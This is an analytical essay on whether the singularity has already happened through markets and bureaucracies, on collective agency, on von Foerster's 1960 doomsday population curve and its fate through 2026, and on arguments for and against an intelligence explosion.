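### Whether a halt can last

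In 1975 biologists delayed recombinant DNA technology, but opponents of mirror bacteria want no one ever to create them. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gives a reason to doubt that such a permanent halt is possible. It holds that people will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He suggests that even if funders neglect a line of research, general progress may eventually make it so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

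The conjecture is not true by definition. Bostrom notes that it would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop no matter how long people tried, or if people could develop one but never did. He also grants that people could obtain a capability without using it.

Recombinant DNA easily fits Bostrom's conjecture, since biologists obtained the capability after a short delay. Embryo editing fits too, but it shows that the conjecture implies little about control. Scientists can already edit embryos, if imperfectly, and nearly all of them have chosen not to produce children that way. If every country banned the practice forever, the conjecture would still be true, and people would have kept control of what matters most to parents and children. Human cloning may be similar. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although Dolly the sheep was born in 1996.

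Having the capability to make mirror bacteria is almost the same as using it, because a single success in one laboratory might be enough to cause the harm. People who oppose making them therefore need the conjecture to be false, at least for this organism. RAND's *Mirror Life* describes the aim as a world in which every actor able to create mirror life chooses not to, "now and in the future".

Even a small annual risk makes a permanent halt hard to sustain. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody creates a mirror bacterium. The chance that nobody does so in *T* years is 0.99^*T*, which is about 90 percent over ten years, 37 percent over a hundred and less than 1 percent over five hundred. If the annual risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the chance that nobody ever creates one is about 82 percent. So a permanent halt is possible without perfect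 compliance, but only if the risk keeps falling.

It is not yet clear whether the risk will rise or fall. A halt of a few years cannot test the conjecture, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. Laws that cover private laboratories would lower the risk, as would screening orders for synthetic DNA, which The Straits Times recommends. Cheaper ways to make mirror molecules by ordinary chemistry would also help, because they would remove the best reason to build a mirror cell. But the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that progress in making the parts could make the whole organism cheaper and simpler to build, so that more people could attempt it.

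## Markets and bureaucracies: the argument that the singularity has already happened

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria want to prevent something that nobody has made yet. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks it is too late to prevent the singularity, because it has already come and gone. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identified it with the industrial revolution and wrote that it was "over by the close of 1918". (In physics, our past light cone is everything that could have affected us by now.)

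### Six marks of the singularity

Shalizi listed six things that people expect of the singularity and wrote "Check" after each one. He gave few examples, but others are easy to find.

One mark of a singularity is exponential technological growth that even geniuses can't extrapolate. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons, one of the best economists of his century, calculated that if British coal use kept growing by 3.5 percent a year, it would reach about 2,600 million tons in 1961. He concluded that the growth would have to stop, and feared for Britain's prosperity when it did. Britain used less than 200 million tons in 1961 and was much richer than in 1865, partly because engines had become more efficient and oil had replaced much of the coal.

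Shalizi's list also includes a disorienting transformation of human life and the "annihilation" of the constraints of space and time. By 1851 more people in England and Wales lived in towns than in the countryside, which had probably never happened in a large country before. News took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship until 1866, when the first lasting telegraph cable cut the time to minutes.

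The "embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines" is a looser match. People who expect this from a future singularity usually mean brain implants or copying minds into computers. Factory workers had to keep pace with their machines, but few embraced it. Before the First World War, the Futurists, a group of Italian artists and writers, did welcome the idea of merging with motors, but they never achieved it.

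The two remaining marks in Shalizi's post go beyond rapid change. He says the industrial revolution created vast, inhuman systems for processing information: the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public and private. He calls them "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's description of the state, and says they treat people like straw dogs, figures that the ancient Chinese honored during a ceremony and then threw away. He also says these systems have a drive to expand. He chose "drive" reluctantly, because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human for things that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

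This makes the post poor support for the idea of a collective mind. Shalizi's monsters calculate and expand, but by his account they don't think or want anything. His singularity therefore can't be Vinge's, which has to be caused by superhuman intelligence, or Good's, which starts with an ultraintelligent machine. The claim is plausible in Ulam's sense of ever faster change in human life. But the checklist doesn't specify how fast the change has to be, a question others have tried to answer by fitting curves to world population growth.

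Resemblances are also easy to find. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised this objection after the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the superintelligent AI that people fear to runaway capitalism. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, parodies the comparison by suggesting that physicists believe in black holes because physics departments suck up all the money in a university. Alexander accepted that corporations and AI might work alike, since both can pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. But this similarity can't show that dangerous AI will never exist, just as fusion in stars is no reason to doubt that engineers can build a fusion power plant.

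The same objection applies to a conclusion that the political scientist Henry Farrell drew from Shalizi's post. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell wrote that people who properly understand markets, bureaucracy and democracy "stop worrying about the Singularity", because it has already happened. But even if one singularity has already happened, another could still follow.

### From 1918 to two centuries and counting

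Shalizi didn't explain why he chose 1918. He also called the singularity "the long nineteenth century", a period that historians usually end with the First World War, so he may have followed them. The date seems early, because antibiotics, nuclear weapons and electronic computers all came later, and the world's population has more than quadrupled since.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi write that the singularity "began two centuries ago" with the industrial revolution, and they treat AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution". They cite the 2010 post but don't repeat its claim that the singularity ended in 1918, which would be hard to reconcile with AI being a further stage of it.

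The new version fits the history better, but it is a weaker claim. Ulam's singularity was a point after which human affairs could not go on as before, whereas a process that has lasted two hundred years is more like the normal course of human affairs. It is also hard to think of a new technology that wouldn't count as another stage. The new version therefore claims little more than that industrialization has been a long series of upheavals, which few historians would dispute.

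### A tin shortage with prices

The essay is more informative about how the older systems work. Farrell and Shalizi call markets, bureaucracies and democracy social technologies, or institutions that process information and coordinate people, and they include AI as another. All four rely on coarse-graining, which replaces complicated facts with a summary that omits most details but is good enough to act on.

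In a macaque troop, weaker animals signal submission to stronger ones, and the signals add up to a rough ranking. A macaque can use the ranking to decide whether to fight, without remembering every earlier fight. Villagers can keep track of each other through gossip, but millions of strangers need something more impersonal, such as a price.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained what a price does by imagining a shortage of tin, caused either by the loss of a source or by somebody finding a new use for it. He thought it significant that the people who use tin don't need to know which of these happened. He gave no figures, but an example with invented ones shows why they don't need to know.

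Suppose the world's mines produce 40 tons of tin a month, and four manufacturers buy 10 tons each at $10 a kilogram. Each of them would switch to a substitute at a different price:

| Manufacturer | Switches if tin costs more than |
|---|---|
| Toys | $11 |
| Bearings | $12 |
| Food cans | $18 |
| Solder | $30 |

A mine floods and output falls to 30 tons. At $10 the manufacturers still want 40 tons, so they bid against each other and the price rises. When it passes $11, the toy maker switches to aluminum. The others want exactly 30 tons, so the price settles between $11 and $12.

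Now suppose the mine stays open, but a new electronics company wants 10 tons and would pay up to $25. Buyers want 50 tons and the mines produce 40. Again the price passes $11, the toy maker drops out, and the price settles between $11 and $12. The toy maker can't tell the two events apart and doesn't need to, because the right response to both is to switch to aluminum. His extra demand makes aluminum slightly more expensive, so people who have never bought tin also adjust.

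An official who wanted to ration the tin directly would have to find out what substitutes every manufacturer had, and the manufacturers would have a good reason to exaggerate how badly they needed tin. Hayek thought it "just conceivably possible" that one mind with all the information could reach the same solution as the market, but no such mind exists, so the market can solve a problem that no individual can.

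Hayek was right that the cause doesn't matter for the toy maker's decision this month, but a company deciding whether to open a new mine needs to know if the flooded one will reopen next year. The price also reflects what people can pay, not how much they need the tin. If a charity canning food for refugees could afford no more than $11, it would lose its tin just as the toy maker did. As Farrell notes, Hayek accepted that markets are incapable of justice.

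Governments have tried to control the real tin market. From 1956 the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries, bought tin when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive, which kept the price within limits for years. But high prices encouraged mining in Brazil, which wasn't a member, and led manufacturers to use aluminum instead. In October 1985 the council ran out of money and the price fell by about half. Its members had collective control over too few of the market's participants to keep the price up.

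### Who gains from a summary

Buyers who rely on a summary depend on whoever defined its categories. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that people could buy it without inspecting it. Farrell and Shalizi draw on the historian William Cronon's account of how the owners of grain elevators, the tall warehouses that stored the grain, profited from this grading at the farmers' expense.

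Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wheat scoring at least 90 for quality counts as first grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while second-grade wheat sells for 90 cents. An elevator owner pays $190 for 100 bushels that score 98 and 100 bushels that score 84. The mixture scores 91, so he sells all 200 bushels as first grade for $200. He makes the extra $10 because the better wheat scored eight points above the minimum, for which its farmer was paid nothing extra.

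Many farmers felt that somebody was robbing them but found it hard to explain how. Illinois helped them in 1871 by putting Chicago's grain grading under state inspectors and limiting what the elevators could charge for storage. In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to set such limits. People changed the market's rules in this case, although Shalizi's phrase about cold monsters suggests that they can only endure it.

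Summaries can also mislead the people in charge. Under Mao, Chinese provinces reported harvests much larger than the actual ones, and the central government took grain based on those reports. More than 30 million people starved. The leaders could have stopped taking the grain, but they relied on figures that their own demands had encouraged officials to inflate.

Farrell and Shalizi also think of large language models as coarse-grainings of the enormous body of text that developers train them on. They doubt that AI can replace bureaucracies, because officials have to weigh goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for instance, the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation can show which matters more. This is a good argument against expecting a machine to find the correct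 answer, but human officials can't find one either. The political disagreement would remain whoever did the paperwork, so it isn't a reason to think a machine couldn't do the paperwork.

### Broader uses of the word "intelligence"

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called markets and bureaucracies artificial intelligences and argued that they share two features with machine learning. All three reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, boxes on a form or pixels, and all three find patterns in those inputs without identifying what causes the patterns. Kepler similarly found that the planets move in ellipses two-thirds of a century before Newton explained why. Danzig made an exception for the upper levels of a bureaucracy, where supervisors do think about causes.

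The three systems get their information in different ways, which he summarizes as "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge". A shopper reveals what she wants by buying it, a taxpayer fills in a form because the law requires it, and AI developers collect text that people wrote for other purposes.

Danzig and Shalizi disagree mostly about words, since Danzig also describes markets as "mindless and purposeless". He calls something intelligent if it takes in information and produces something more valuable by a process that is hard to follow. He accepts that what is hard to follow depends on the observer, writing that intelligence, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder. Calling the market intelligent in this loose sense tells us little about whether it has a mind. Danzig wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and his statement that only humans have insight into causes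 is much harder to defend in 2026.

Danzig's comparison is more useful for thinking about how to control machines. People at first defended markets and bureaucracies as neutral and efficient, then brought in auditors, inspectors and judges as their failures became obvious. He expects something similar with machines. He recommends supervising them like junior officials, with probation and repeated reviews, because a single round of testing isn't enough for a machine that keeps changing. But societies took centuries to develop controls over markets and bureaucracies, and he thinks they will have much less time with machines.

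The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's summary of a talk he gave in November 2025 (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*). His examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which he said have "capabilities that humans do not have on their own".

Markets and bureaucracies can do things no individual can, but so can the pencil industry. If this ability counts as superintelligence, it is also hard to explain why states and religions existed for thousands of years without setting off an intelligence explosion, while most people's living standards hardly rose. Either they are not superintelligent in Good's sense, or superintelligence needs something else before it can cause an explosion.

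Weyl's best example is kaizen, a system of gradual improvement in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the rest of the production process, which helped them improve their own step. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so Weyl said "you have to take a bet" on what is most relevant. This selection is also a coarse-graining, but it carries more information than a price. Managers could also change it if they had bet wrongly, and in this respect a factory is easier to redirect than a market.

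### A group that contradicts itself

Farrell and Shalizi write that the older systems lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality, meaning beliefs and goals. Work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit suggests that this is true of markets but not of all organizations.

Pettit describes a more extreme case of the discursive dilemma than that of the board that voted to build a plant only one of its three directors wanted. Three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the cost.

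| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Bearable cost? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is perfectly consistent. But the majority accepts all three reasons for giving up the raise, and everybody votes against giving it up.

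No voting rule can solve this in general. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, on logically connected questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, settle every question in the same way using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The workers therefore have to give something up. They could vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion, but then they would lose a raise that all three wanted to keep. Or they could vote on everything, notice the contradiction, and decide which answer to change. Either way, they have to reason from the group's opinions and not just from their own. If they record the result and new members later treat it as binding, the company has a view that guides what it does, survives a change of members, and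 differs from what its members think. It is reasonable to call such a group an agent. The workers do all the reasoning, but they couldn't explain the company's decision by pointing to what each of them believes about the raise.

A market does not pass the same test. Traders also remove inconsistencies, but they do it for profit, and none of them has to care whether prices are consistent. If tin costs $11 a kilogram in London and $13 in Rotterdam, and shipping costs $1, a trader can make $1 a kilogram by buying in London and selling in Rotterdam. Traders will keep doing this until the gap is no more than the cost of shipping.

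A market also has no commitments. Nobody has to justify a rise in the price of tin from $10 on Monday to $12 on Tuesday, whereas if the workers decide in May that their wiring is dangerous and in June that it is harmless, they should be able to say what they learned in between. Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market", but he explained this by the overlap between what different people can see. The buyers' and sellers' own aims are enough to account for it, so a market is not a unified agent.

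Bureaucracies fall between the workers and the market. A tax office has written rules and precedents, and a court can make it treat similar cases alike, so it has some of the workers' means of correcting itself. But the political scientist Herbert Simon and two co-authors, whom Farrell and Shalizi quote, observed that an agency's goals seldom form a single connected chain. The War Production Board, for example, had to keep trading off military needs against civilian ones. People have conflicting goals too, so such conflicts don't prevent a single bureaucracy from being an agent. This reasoning doesn't extend to all the world's bureaucracies together, because they have no common procedure for noticing that they contradict each other.

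### Fifty thousand people against Garry Kasparov

Even an organization that is an agent may not be very clever. In another blog post, from 2015, Alexander denied that organizations are superintelligences. He argued that no team of ordinary eight-year-olds, however large, could beat a grandmaster at chess. AISafety.info made a similar point about corporations with its examples of the one-minute operating system and general relativity.

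One reader of AISafety.info's article replied that a sufficiently clever organization of ordinary minds might reproduce a greater mind. This is right in principle. Suppose a chess program needs a billion simple steps to choose a move. A thousand children, each doing one step every ten seconds without sleeping, would choose the move in about four months. They would play very well, but only because somebody else had written the program. Alexander's claim is more plausible for a team that has to work out how to play on its own.

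AI Impacts, a research group, points out that nobody can easily separate a person into different cognitive modules, which limits a designer's freedom in building an intelligence out of humans.

A 1999 chess game is a partial test of Alexander's view. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played against "the World" on a Microsoft website. Each side had 24 hours per move, and anybody could vote on the World's moves. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, as the physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Kasparov versus the World*. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said he often couldn't tell who was ahead and that he had put more energy into this game than into any other, including his world championship games.

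Many of the voters were poor players. On one turn, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. Bad votes did little harm because they were scattered. Suppose there are 30 possible moves, half the voters choose at random, and the other half split evenly between two good moves. Each good move then gets about 27 percent of the vote, and each of the others gets less than 2 percent.

Voting on each move separately has another weakness, closer to the problem of the three workers. The team can start one plan and continue with another, even if each voter has a sensible plan. The World avoided this largely because of Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of its four official advisers. She read the public forum, corresponded with stronger players, and kept a tree of possible moves and replies that everyone could consult. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.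 Kasparov thought the game turned decisively in his favor only after move 51.

Some people concluded that Kasparov had really been playing Krush. Krush disagreed, because many of her recommendations drew on other people's ideas. The ratings of chess players support her to some extent. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Krush 300 to 400 points below Kasparov. At 350 points, she would expect to score about 0.12. Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who sent her ideas during the game, was about 150 points below Kasparov and would expect about 0.30. Holding Kasparov level for 50 moves was therefore more than one would expect from either of them alone.

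However, these ratings come from ordinary games, and the slow pace of this game took away some of Kasparov's advantages. Everybody had time to look up openings, move the pieces around on a real board and consult a computer. But Kasparov also had assistants and computers, and he could read much of the World's discussion, which is a considerable advantage in chess.

Chess suits a team unusually well. Players can divide up the branches of a tree, and if one of them finds a winning reply, the others can check it. People couldn't divide up the search for general relativity this way, because nobody knew what the branches were. So the game shows that a well-organized group can think better than its members on a problem they can split into parts. That is somewhat surprising on Alexander's view, but the game doesn't test his argument about eight-year-olds, because the World team had grandmasters.

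Organization mattered more than numbers. In an earlier, similar game, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a worldwide team that coordinated much less well. The tournament player guessed that just three grandmasters, each clearly weaker than Kasparov, would be favorites against him if they analyzed together at one move a day. If he was right, most of the 50,000 voters contributed little beyond following good advice.

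## The doomsday equation of 1960: whether growth reached a singularity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot treated the whole human race as one side in a game against nature. They used this idea to explain why the world's population had been growing faster and faster. Their article in *Science*, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, takes its title from the date on which the population would become infinite, a mathematical singularity, if the trend continued. The exact day was probably a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years.

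### Fruit flies and people

If a population of *N* grows by a fraction *a* every year, then

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

If *a* is constant, *N* grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because a larger population has to share the same food. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, rises quickly and then levels off.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and in principle the coalitions could merge until humanity was like "a single person playing a two-person game with nature". A larger coalition should play better, so *a* should rise with *N*. They tried the formula

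*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

and left the data to determine *a*₀ and *k*. Putting this into the first equation gives d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*). It follows that the quantity *N*^(−1/*k*) falls by the same amount, *a*₀/*k*, every year. Something that keeps falling by the same amount reaches zero on a definite date, and when *N*^(−1/*k*) is zero, *N* is infinite. If τ is the number of years left until then, the population is *K*/τ^*k*, where *K* is another constant.

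They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

with the singularity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

Because *k* is so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles the growth rate. The doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/*k*))τ, or about 0.50τ, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. At the start of 1960, with 66.87 years left, the next doubling should have taken about 34 years, and the two after that about 17 and 8 years.

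The calculation requires only that the growth rate rise with population, not that humanity act as a single player. That could happen if everybody pursued their own ends and copied useful inventions from each other, as the learners do in Henrich's model. A good fit is therefore not evidence that humanity acts as one agent.

The curve also fails for the distant past. It implies that the population was a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The three researchers noticed this and suggested that people must once have been too scattered to communicate. That explanation is sensible, but it means the equation describes one period of history, not a general law of human population.

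### What happened to the population

The equation's record after 1960 looks like this, in billions of people:

| Year | Years left (τ) | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 32.87 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 16.87 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 | 7.8 |

Although the equation was a joke, it predicted world population remarkably well for three decades. The economist Javier Birchenall, in an essay quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), notes that the curve beat the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating growth. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says the population was still ahead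 of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026) reports that it fell behind around 1993. The two dates hardly conflict, because the curve and the population were almost equal then.

However, the total population is a misleading test of the equation. IBTimes UK puts peak population growth at about 2.3 percent a year, in 1963, when the equation predicted only about 1.5 percent. The population therefore rose well above the predicted curve. The growth rate then fell while the predicted rate kept rising, and by the second half of the 1970s the actual rate was the lower of the two. In 1990 the total still appeared to fit the equation, although the acceleration it describes had ended more than twenty years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*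 (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

The curve was bound to fail because it requires a growth rate of about 0.99/τ, which is 4 percent a year in 2002 and 14 percent in 2020. Hardly any country has ever grown by more than 4 percent a year through births alone. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev adds, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, that falling mortality, especially among children, caused most of the rapid growth of recent centuries. Once most children survive, further declines in child mortality add little growth.

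On November 13, 2026, with about 8.3 billion people alive, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a palace in Vienna. Many of them laughed at the prediction, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

### A regulator of births

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people could avoid doomsday with a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady much as a thermostat holds a temperature. If people live for 50 years on average, about one in fifty dies each year, so a steady population needs one birth a year for every fifty people. They calculated that the world would have to cut its birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

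They did not make clear how anyone would do this. They mentioned legislation, heavy taxes on large families and emigration into space, but only as ideas that others had already suggested. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds the article opaque on whether they had birth control or coercion in mind. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in public that he was joking. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then had to rewrite it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

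The birth rate fell by more than half without a world regulator. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and about four in the mid-1970s. They now have about 2.2, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes the fall to factors including easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the growth of cities.

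Some governments did try to regulate births. India's government sterilized millions of people in 1976, many of them under pressure, and lost the next election. China limited most urban couples to one child from 1980 until 2015. But Chinese fertility had already dropped from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three during the 1970s, partly because of an earlier government campaign for late marriage and small families. China now wants more births and allows three children, yet its birth rate in 2025 was the lowest recorded, at 5.6 per thousand people, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). So a determined state can lower its birth rate, with terrible harm to some of its citizens, but has much more trouble raising it.

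Ediev says that people turned out to have the regulator built in, because surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. Comparing this to a thermostat is too generous, because a thermostat turns the heating back on when the room gets cold, whereas fertility has not recovered in the many countries where it is now well below two. Couples make decisions about their own families rather than the size of the world's population.

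No individual could have stopped population growth, and no government had authority over more than a part of it. It slowed anyway, because hundreds of millions of couples decided, for private reasons, to have fewer children. The fact that nobody controls a trend is therefore a poor reason to expect it to continue.

### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* instead of *N*. If growth is hyperbolic with *k* equal to 1, 1/*N* falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity, so a reader can judge the fit by checking whether the plot is straight.

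From about 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700, the line was only about a quarter as steep. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster's single curve for two thousand years should have been two curves, and only the later one pointed to the 2020s. Birchenall similarly argues that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

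After 2000 the points bend away from the line and no longer head for zero. Yakovenko describes this with a formula that physicists use for curves that approach each other without crossing:

*N* = 263 billion / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, this formula is almost the same as the hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root is zero, so the population peaks at 263/32, or about 8.2 billion, and then declines.

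The peak is the weak part of his work. The formula is symmetrical, so the population has to fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before, from about 8.2 billion to 5.8 billion in 2062. More than 60 million people die every year now, and that number will increase as populations age, so around 2.5 billion people would die in those 32 years. For the population to fall by 2.4 billion, births would have to nearly stop. The population has also probably passed his maximum already. Even the World Bank figures he used, which are slightly lower than the UN's, stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and were rising by around 70 million a year.

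The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its demographers count people by age, and the large generations born in recent decades will keep having children even if each family is small. Their forecast may be too high, because fertility has been falling faster than they expected. Wood Mackenzie cites a low UN scenario with a peak of 8.9 billion in 2053. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion in 2056, according to the Russian news site APN, and think world fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant. The dates differ by up to about thirty years, but in all three projections population growth slows and then reverses.

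### Ideas and people

Von Foerster never explained in detail why a larger population should grow faster, but the economist Michael Kremer did in 1993. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population of ten million produces ten times as many inventions as a population of one million. Any number of people can use an invention at once, so the whole population can use all of them. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which allowed people to raise more children. The growth rates of technology and population were therefore both proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1.

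Kremer tested his theory on regions that had lost contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas and Australia from the much larger population of the Old World. By 1500 the Old World had about 5 people per square kilometer, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, which is the order Kremer's theory predicts. Tasmania fits less well, because Henrich's estimate of 4,000 people there gives about 0.06 per square kilometer, twice the Australian figure, although much of Australia is desert. A handful of regions can't prove the theory, since they also had different crops, animals and climates.

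In Kremer's loop, a larger population produces more ideas, which in turn allow the population to grow. The second step broke down in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. In 2019 Scott Alexander argued that this had "cancelled" the singularity, by which he meant the point where world economic output would become infinite. The time it took the world economy to double had been shrinking for thousands of years and seemed to be heading for zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander's explanation is that a richer world used to produce more inventors automatically, and now mostly produces richer people and more machines, such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but don't invent anything.

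The argument makes a persuasive case for the loop but a weaker one about the history. Estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a guess at what each person produced, so the economic curve is not independent evidence. Alexander also reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that the industrial revolution was not a break in the trend, whereas Yakovenko sees a fourfold change of slope at about that time. They used different data and drew different kinds of graph. If people can disagree about whether the industrial revolution shows up in such a curve, we can't learn much from it about a particular year.

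### Eighteen times as many researchers

The first part of Kremer's loop, from people to ideas, has been weakening too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided progress into two factors:

rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so progress per researcher had fallen to an eighteenth. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that it had fallen to about a forty-first of its 1930s level. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research that often to keep growing at the same rate.

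These numbers depend on how one measures progress. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding about 2,300 in 1971 and a few billion in 2014, so by the number added, each researcher achieved far more in 2014. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economists usually define steady growth as a steady percentage, and because buyers presumably care more about how much faster a new computer is than how many transistors it has. Percentages are also the right measure for testing acceleration, because self-reinforcing progress should make each percentage gain easier, whereas these gains got harder.

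Advances in science and technology still make further advances easier. Chip designers use computers to design better chips, and nobody could draw several billion transistors by hand. But this help has not been enough to make up for the growing difficulty of making progress. Progress continued at its old rate because governments and companies kept paying for more research, so it looks less like an explosion than like a process that needs more and more effort to keep the same pace.

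Science and technology can't sustain growth forever with human researchers if the population shrinks. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. Jones (2022) showed that living standards would eventually stop rising in such a world.

### Whether civilization has already had its explosion

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used a similar history to argue against I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that a human brain can do little on its own, and that most of our intelligence lies outside it, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, civilization as a whole improves itself, and has done so for thousands of years. Yet he saw only roughly steady progress, even in science, where the numbers of people and computers had grown exponentially. He concluded that a self-improving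 AI would meet the same obstacles, such as harder problems and the growing effort of keeping up with everybody else's work.

Ted Chiang made a related argument in the *New Yorker* in 2021, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. If a programmer writes a better compiler and uses it to translate itself, the new compiler will run faster. Repeating the step gains nothing, because the compiler can't invent further improvements. Chiang accepted that self-improvement makes sense for civilization, because people invent things like Arabic numerals that make other people more capable. But this takes many people, and he saw no reason to expect one clever machine to do this alone.

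Both are describing a collective intelligence, and they are right that it has improved itself without exploding in their lifetimes. Over a longer period, however, population growth accelerated greatly, though too gradually for anyone to notice from one year to the next. By Yakovenko's fit, the population took about 1,900 years to double ten thousand years ago, and at the peak rate of 1963 it would have taken about 30. The acceleration lasted only as long as progress kept producing more people to think.

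Defenders of the explosion can also answer, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did to Chollet in 2017, that human brains have hardly changed in all this time. People have improved their knowledge and tools, but they have never built a better brain, or even produced a trained chemist in less than about twenty-five years. AI might change this. Alexander argued that if a company can turn money into researchers by buying more computers, the old loop starts again, with computers in place of children. The machines wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people.

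By Bloom and colleagues' figures, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI systems did all the research on chips, and each doubling let the same budget run twice as many of them, the number of researchers would double while the task got only 14 percent harder. The next doubling would then take 57 percent as long. If the first took two years, the following ones would take 1.14 years, then 0.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years, which is the same kind of singularity as von Foerster's, but in chips instead of population.

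The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for the whole economy. The figures imply that each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much research as the previous one. If a society became twice as productive and spent twice as much on research, its growth would still slow unless AI researchers also became much cheaper.

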